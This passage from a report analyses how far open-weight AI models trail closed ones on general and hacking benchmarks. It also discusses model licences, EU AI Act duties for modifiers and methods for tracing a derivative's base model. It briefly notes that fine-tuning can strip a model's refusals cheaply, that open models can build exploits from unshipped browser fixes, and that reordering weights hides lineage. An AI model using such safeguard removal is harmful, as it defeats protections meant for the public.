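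Mozilla's data also show open models improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. In *Prediction*, Dborin predicted that a frontier open model, one as good as the best closed models, would be released on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of three months.

### Estimates from 2026

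Epoch AI averages the lag over every day instead of measuring it at model releases. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months for the period since January 2023.

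"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. But K2.6's score has an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, so it may be as good. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

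Some estimates cover hacking skills specifically. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. For October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not mean the gap widened after July. Epoch also found a lag of about 7 months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to train for specifically.

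Raschka's figures also show how much the lag depends on who releases weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights, the lag that month would have been about six months instead of three.

### Why the answer changes with the benchmark

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and several organisations compared it with closed models. The table includes results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also quotes the developer's claim.

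| Test | Run by | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding benchmarks | Z.ai | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

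One reason for the spread is that a model can be good at some things and poor at others. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, on nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions, average | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
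| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

In mathematics, DeepSeek was level with the closed models, but all three scored close to the maximum. One of the competitions has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. One lucky answer could therefore change the estimated lag by months.

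To combine the tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of success at

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, so a model that took harder tasks than another is not penalised for it. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

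Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* describes its Progress Index as the same type of estimate. The method puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests, but someone still has to choose the tests and their weights. CAISI gives equal weight to mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's lag would have been shorter with more weight on mathematics.

The choice of tests can change when an open model appears to have caught up. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up with GPT-4o in July 2024, a lag of only 71 days. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead scales its results to the best model of each era. It gives Llama 3.1 a score of 86 and GPT-4o 95.5, and finds no open match for GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 that December. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* compares two indexes. A graph based on the Intelligence Index showed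 the lag collapsing in recent months, while one based on Epoch's index looked quite different.

### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

Many researchers think the shorter estimates make open models look better than they are, because developers may have tuned them to the public tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

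*How far behind are open models* reports the same difference across 17 benchmarks. The analysis sets thresholds on each test, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed 4.3 months later. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

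Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can have faults that worsen a model's performance. Some companies that make closed models have had access to parts of two of the private tests, which could have raised their models' scores. Private tests also tend to involve different kinds of task, so part of the difference between public and private results may come from harder or longer tasks rather than from secrecy. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, which is private, and by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

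According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects believes that closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training directly on user feedback. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets the larger gap AISI found on simulated networks as a sign that open models generalise less well to unfamiliar work. AISI treats that gap as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

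Kimi K3's results were especially uneven. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In the joint UK–US tests, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A model trained on another's answers might imitate them well on familiar questions but fail where it has to work out its own approach. Nobody has tested this on K3, and its forks have since provided evidence for a simpler explanation.

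### Whether tests of base models understate derivatives

In the joint assessment, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the leading US models. In this test, a model must build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Cognition later ran the same test on its forks of K3. Its scores are not strictly comparable with the institutes', but SWE-2 scored 36%, close to K3's result, so differences in set-up probably explain little of the 80% that SWE-2.1 reached in November.

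This suggests that K3 was weak at building attacks largely because it had too little of the right training. A measurement in July would have put K3 far behind the leading US models, but by November a fork of it matched their July average.

AISI says its figures probably slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not adjust its set-up for them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although open models cost less. A full-length attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek, though the extra attempts would help only with tasks that DeepSeek sometimes completes.

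SWE-2.1 is also a limited example because it is a closed fork, so its hacking skill has not spread to everyone who can download K3. Closed developers also keep training their models, and Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher than SWE-2.1. A fork that excels at one skill does not replace a general model either.

Both sides can be right because they are estimating different things. A company choosing a general assistant should pay more attention to the longer lags from private tests. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know how good the best derivative could become at the most dangerous task, which a general index of base models can badly understate.

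For such a decision, a model's ability may matter more than how far it is behind the best. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October. Even so, according to Epoch AI, it could build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### What one graphics card can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best closed ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. This lag covers the whole path from a closed model to a home computer. The table gives the lags of two models released that summer, calculated from Epoch's data, with the first closed model to match each score in brackets.

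| Test | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 11 months (o1-mini) | 8 months (o1) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 15 months (GPT-4o) | 8 months (o1) |
| Intelligence Index | 8 months (o1) | 6 months (o3-mini) |
| LMArena (votes by users) | 15 months (GPT-4o) | 8 months (o1) |

At 16 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up about 61 GB, nearly twice the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. It fits only after quantisation, so a user at home may get results slightly worse than these scores. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag longer.

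In 2023, quantisation was enough to fit the strongest open coding models on a home computer, but those models had 34 billion weights, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. To fit into 32 GB, GLM-5.2 could use no more than 0.34 bits per weight, even if none of the memory were set aside for the text being processed. Kimi K3 is almost four times as large as GLM-5.2. No existing method compresses a model that far and leaves it usable, so personal computers can catch up only if someone trains a much better small model.

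Capable open-weight models have been reaching personal computers quickly. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. By 17 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was within a point of it on the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026). Its 27 billion weights take up about 15 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Since GLM-5.2 had only matched GPT-5.4 from March, the smaller model was at least five months behind the closed frontier, assuming that revisions to the index had not changed that match.

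One index is not enough to show that the two models are equally capable. At the estimated 2 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B can store about 7 GB of information and GLM-5.2 about 188 GB. A small model can learn to reason well, but it has less room for rarely used facts, such as the details of an obscure programming library. It can partly make up for this by looking things up.

A small model can also be useful well before it matches the best models. In a discussion under *How far behind are open models*, a programmer with access to Claude Opus 4.6 reported sometimes choosing the older Qwen3.6 27B for coding. It needs close supervision, which helps the programmer keep understanding the code. QLoRA can also fine-tune models of this size on a single 24 GB card. Once a developer publishes a strong small base model, hobbyists can again make specialised versions within days, as they did with Code Llama.

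## Licences, legal duties and tracing a derivative's origin

Hobbyists who fine-tune a small model at home and companies that build products on Kimi both receive the weights under a licence, whose conditions usually extend to derivatives. In the European Union, someone who changes a model enough can also take on some of its developer's legal duties. Enforcing these licences and duties requires knowing which model a derivative came from, and the derivative's maker does not always disclose it.

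### What the licences allow

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both written for software, let anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also grants rights under the contributors' patents and requires people to mark any changed files they distribute. Someone who fine-tunes a model released under either licence can keep the result private or sell it.

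Meta released Code Llama under its Llama 2 Community License, which also covers the versions by Phind and WizardLM. It adds three restrictions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release needs separate permission.
- Nobody may use the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives.
- Users must follow Meta's use policy, which bans making malware and developing illegal weapons, among other things.

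The user threshold refers to a single month, so it affected only companies that were already very large in mid-2023. The rule on outputs restricts distillation, so a team could use Code Llama's answers to train another version of Code Llama, but not to train a DeepSeek model.

Moonshot AI (2025) published Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added clause. If a commercial product uses the model or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must prominently display "Kimi K2". Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, pointed out that the clause does not say what counts as a derivative work or how to count users when a licensee passes the model on to others. Duan also found it unclear whether a company "uses" Kimi for its product if it only has Kimi clean the data for training its own model.

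The licence for Kimi K3 keeps the display clause, with the new name, and adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives. Offering a product that uses the model only within particular features does not count as selling access. A coding agent built on a K3 fork therefore probably needs no agreement, though it may have to display the name. Neither condition applies to internal use or to companies that get K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified hosting partner.

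| Licence | Who needs separate permission | Name on a large product | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | nobody | no | none |
| Llama 2 | companies with over 700 million users in mid-2023 | no | use policy, rule on outputs |
| Kimi K2 | nobody | yes | none |
| Kimi K3 | sellers of model access with over $20 million a year | yes | must follow the law |

According to the blog Interconnected, almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed the revenue limit in K3's licence. Even so, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) notes that seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most at Moonshot's price. The matching prices could reflect agreements with Moonshot or the cost of running such a large model.

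MiniMax calls the licence for its M2.7 model "MIT-style", but BestHub reports that it forbids commercial use without written permission.

### Cursor and the Kimi K2.5 licence

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not say that it had built on another company's model. Reports soon identified the base as Kimi K2.5, and its developer, Moonshot, confirmed this on 20 March in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". On the same day, Cursor's Lee Robinson acknowledged the base and stressed that most of the compute had gone into Cursor's own training.

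K2.5's licence has the same display clause as K2's. Cursor passed $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025, according to Digital Applied (2026). That is about $83 million a month, four times the limit. If the public licence had been Cursor's only permission, Composer 2 should have displayed "Kimi K2.5". But a private contract can replace the terms of a public licence, and neither company has published their contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor broke any rule.

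Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach, and public attention gave Moonshot the credit the clause was meant to secure. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 names Kimi K2.5 as the base, and Cognition has named the base models of its forks.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

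The EU AI Act does not say when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

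The threshold is relative because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data. If modifiers do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, they use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the base model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the derivative does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

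#### Code Llama as a hypothetical case

Code Llama predates these rules, and Meta would not have become a new provider by training its own model further, because the Commission treats a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If another company did the same work today, its compute could be compared with Llama 2's by comparing training tokens, since the number of weights stays the same. A third of the compute used to train Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens would correspond to about 667 billion tokens.

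| Further training | Tokens | Share of Llama 2's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Code training, 7B to 34B | 500 billion | 25% |
| Code, Python and long-context training, 34B | 611 billion | 31% |
| Code training, 70B | 1 trillion | 50% |

Only the 70-billion-weight version exceeds the threshold, although code training more than doubled the 34-billion-weight model's HumanEval score. If the other company had been unable to estimate Llama 2's compute, the fixed limit would have applied instead. The 34-billion-weight model would have exceeded that limit, because its code training took 1.0 × 10²³ operations, three times the number allowed.

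Phind's fine-tuning, at about 1/9,700 of the pretraining compute, is nowhere near the threshold, and neither is quantising a model with GPTQ.

#### Composer 2 as a harder case

Robinson estimates that Cursor used three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. Some of that may not count, because for a base without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, and much of the GPU time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. If Robinson meant GPU time and 80% of it went to attempts, the rest would equal 60% of the base's compute, still above the threshold. At 90%, the rest would equal 30%, just below it.

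Composer 2 might also count as a model with systemic risk. Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2. With 32 billion weights used per token, that comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If training K2.5 took at least as many and Cursor then added three times that amount, the total would exceed 10²⁵ operations. For this purpose the Commission does count the computation used to generate private training data, including data that the developer later discards. These figures are rough, and Cursor has not published the numbers needed to check them.

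#### Gaps in the test

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough that most people who fine-tune models take on no new duties. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether several smaller modifications by the same company should be counted together. Three rounds of training, each using 30% of the compute spent up to then, would more than double the total without any round passing a third.

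Compute is also a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most for safety. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that such a derivative poses a significantly different systemic risk. However, the maker would probably not expect to have any duties.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence does not qualify if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama 2's licence and K3's would therefore probably not qualify. Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify, because the Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer but objects to restrictions based on the number of users. The exemption may not matter for K3. The model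 uses 104 billion weights per token, so its training would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as K2 was trained on.

#### Changes in 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

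The EU also amended the AI Act in July, mainly to postpone rules on high-risk uses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the one-third test. When Kimi K3 came out, Interconnected warned of a possible US ban affecting Kimi models.

### How to infer a model's origin

When a maker does not name the base model, outsiders can look for traces of it in the derivative's weights or its answers.

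#### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to those of its base. If the base's weights have a typical size of 0.02 and fine-tuning changes each by about 0.002, the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights would be about 0.995, compared with 1 for identical sets. Two models trained from different random starting weights would have a similarity close to 0, even with the same architecture.

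In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues measured the distance between models' weights in 25 small families and linked the closest models. This identified every parent–child link, but not which model in each pair was the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, uses the shape of the weight distribution to infer which model is the parent.

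Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but defeats a simple position-by-position comparison of weights. Comparing weights also requires access to them, so it can't be done for closed forks such as Composer 2.

#### Reconstructing a family tree from probabilities

Ogawa's team also developed a method that does not need the weights, only the probabilities that each model gives to chosen answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probabilities of its training answers, and later descendants partly keep that increase. For each task, the method calculates δ, the average log-probability per token under model m minus that under a possible parent f. It then scores f as

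s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences and δ_min is the lowest. A true parent should differ from its child on exactly one task, the one used to train the child.

Suppose someone fine-tuned a model on mathematics and then fine-tuned the result on translation to make m. With invented numbers, the possible parents would score as follows:

| Possible parent of m | Maths | Translation | Summaries | Score |
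|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maths model (true parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The original base | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A sibling trained on summaries | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| A child of m trained on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The program calculates this score for every pair of models and picks the family tree with the highest total.

The team tested the new method on families of seven or nine models, built from two Llama models and one Qwen model with 3 to 8 billion weights. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples and 56% of the time when it had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a family of seven. A simpler method, which links models whose next-token predictions agree, scored 62% and 51%. The new method's lead with only similar examples is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.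 The new method's accuracy fell to 23% for the families built from the 8-billion-weight Llama.

Even these results depend on knowing a lot in advance. In the main tests, the investigator knew the original base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and had access to every model in the family. The tests included no merged models, and each model learned one task at a time. In a case like Composer 2, the investigator is trying to identify the base model, and a commercial product may not provide access to the model's probabilities.

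#### Fingerprints of image models

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, traced image generators from their pictures alone. Their method passes each picture x through a fixed neural network φ, keeps only the features that best separate known generators, and averages the result over a set of k pictures:

f = (1/k) Σ Wᵀφ(x) − m

Here W selects the useful features, and m is the average for a separate pool of generated pictures that were resized and compressed in the same way. Subtracting m removes the effects of that processing. The method then assigns the set to the known generator with the nearest fingerprint.

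The method correctly traced 551 of 576 sets for lightly modified models and merges, which usually kept the fingerprint of their base. It traced only 1 of 360 for models heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style. Replacing only the decoder, which turns a model's internal signals into a picture, switched the result from one Stable Diffusion version to another in all 24 sets tested.

Architecture alone does not determine the fingerprint. Playground v2 has the same architecture as SDXL, but its developer trained it from scratch, and its fingerprint was as far from SDXL's as from those of other model families.

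These experiments did not include language models. If text fingerprints behave similarly, they would work best for light fine-tunes and worst for forks like Composer 2, whose makers have the most to lose from a licence dispute. Distillation could also produce false matches, because a student model may write like its teacher.

### What licences and laws can do after release

Large companies have good reasons to follow the rules, because courts and regulators can reach their revenue and customers may ask where a model came from. K3's licence makes most resellers deal with Moonshot, which can help fund further open releases. The EU can also fine non-EU providers that sell there. For commercial products, licences and laws can therefore affect who pays, who gets credit and how much the public learns about a model.

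Licences have much less effect on individuals and small groups. On Hugging Face, about 15% of derivatives list a different licence from their parent model. To enforce its terms, a developer has to find the user, prove where the model came from and go to court, which is hardly worthwhile against a hobbyist. Moonshot's licences contain no detailed rules against misuse. The K3 licence only requires users to obey the law, and someone planning a cyberattack already intends to break it.

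The European Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market. If the model is closed, the provider can comply by switching off access. If its weights are open, the provider can delete the files from Hugging Face and hosting companies can stop offering the model, which would make it harder to find and to run at full size. Copies already downloaded would keep working, as would quantised versions and fine-tunes that their makers have uploaded under other names.

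A developer can change licence terms only for future releases. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, but anyone who had already downloaded K2 could keep using it under the old terms.
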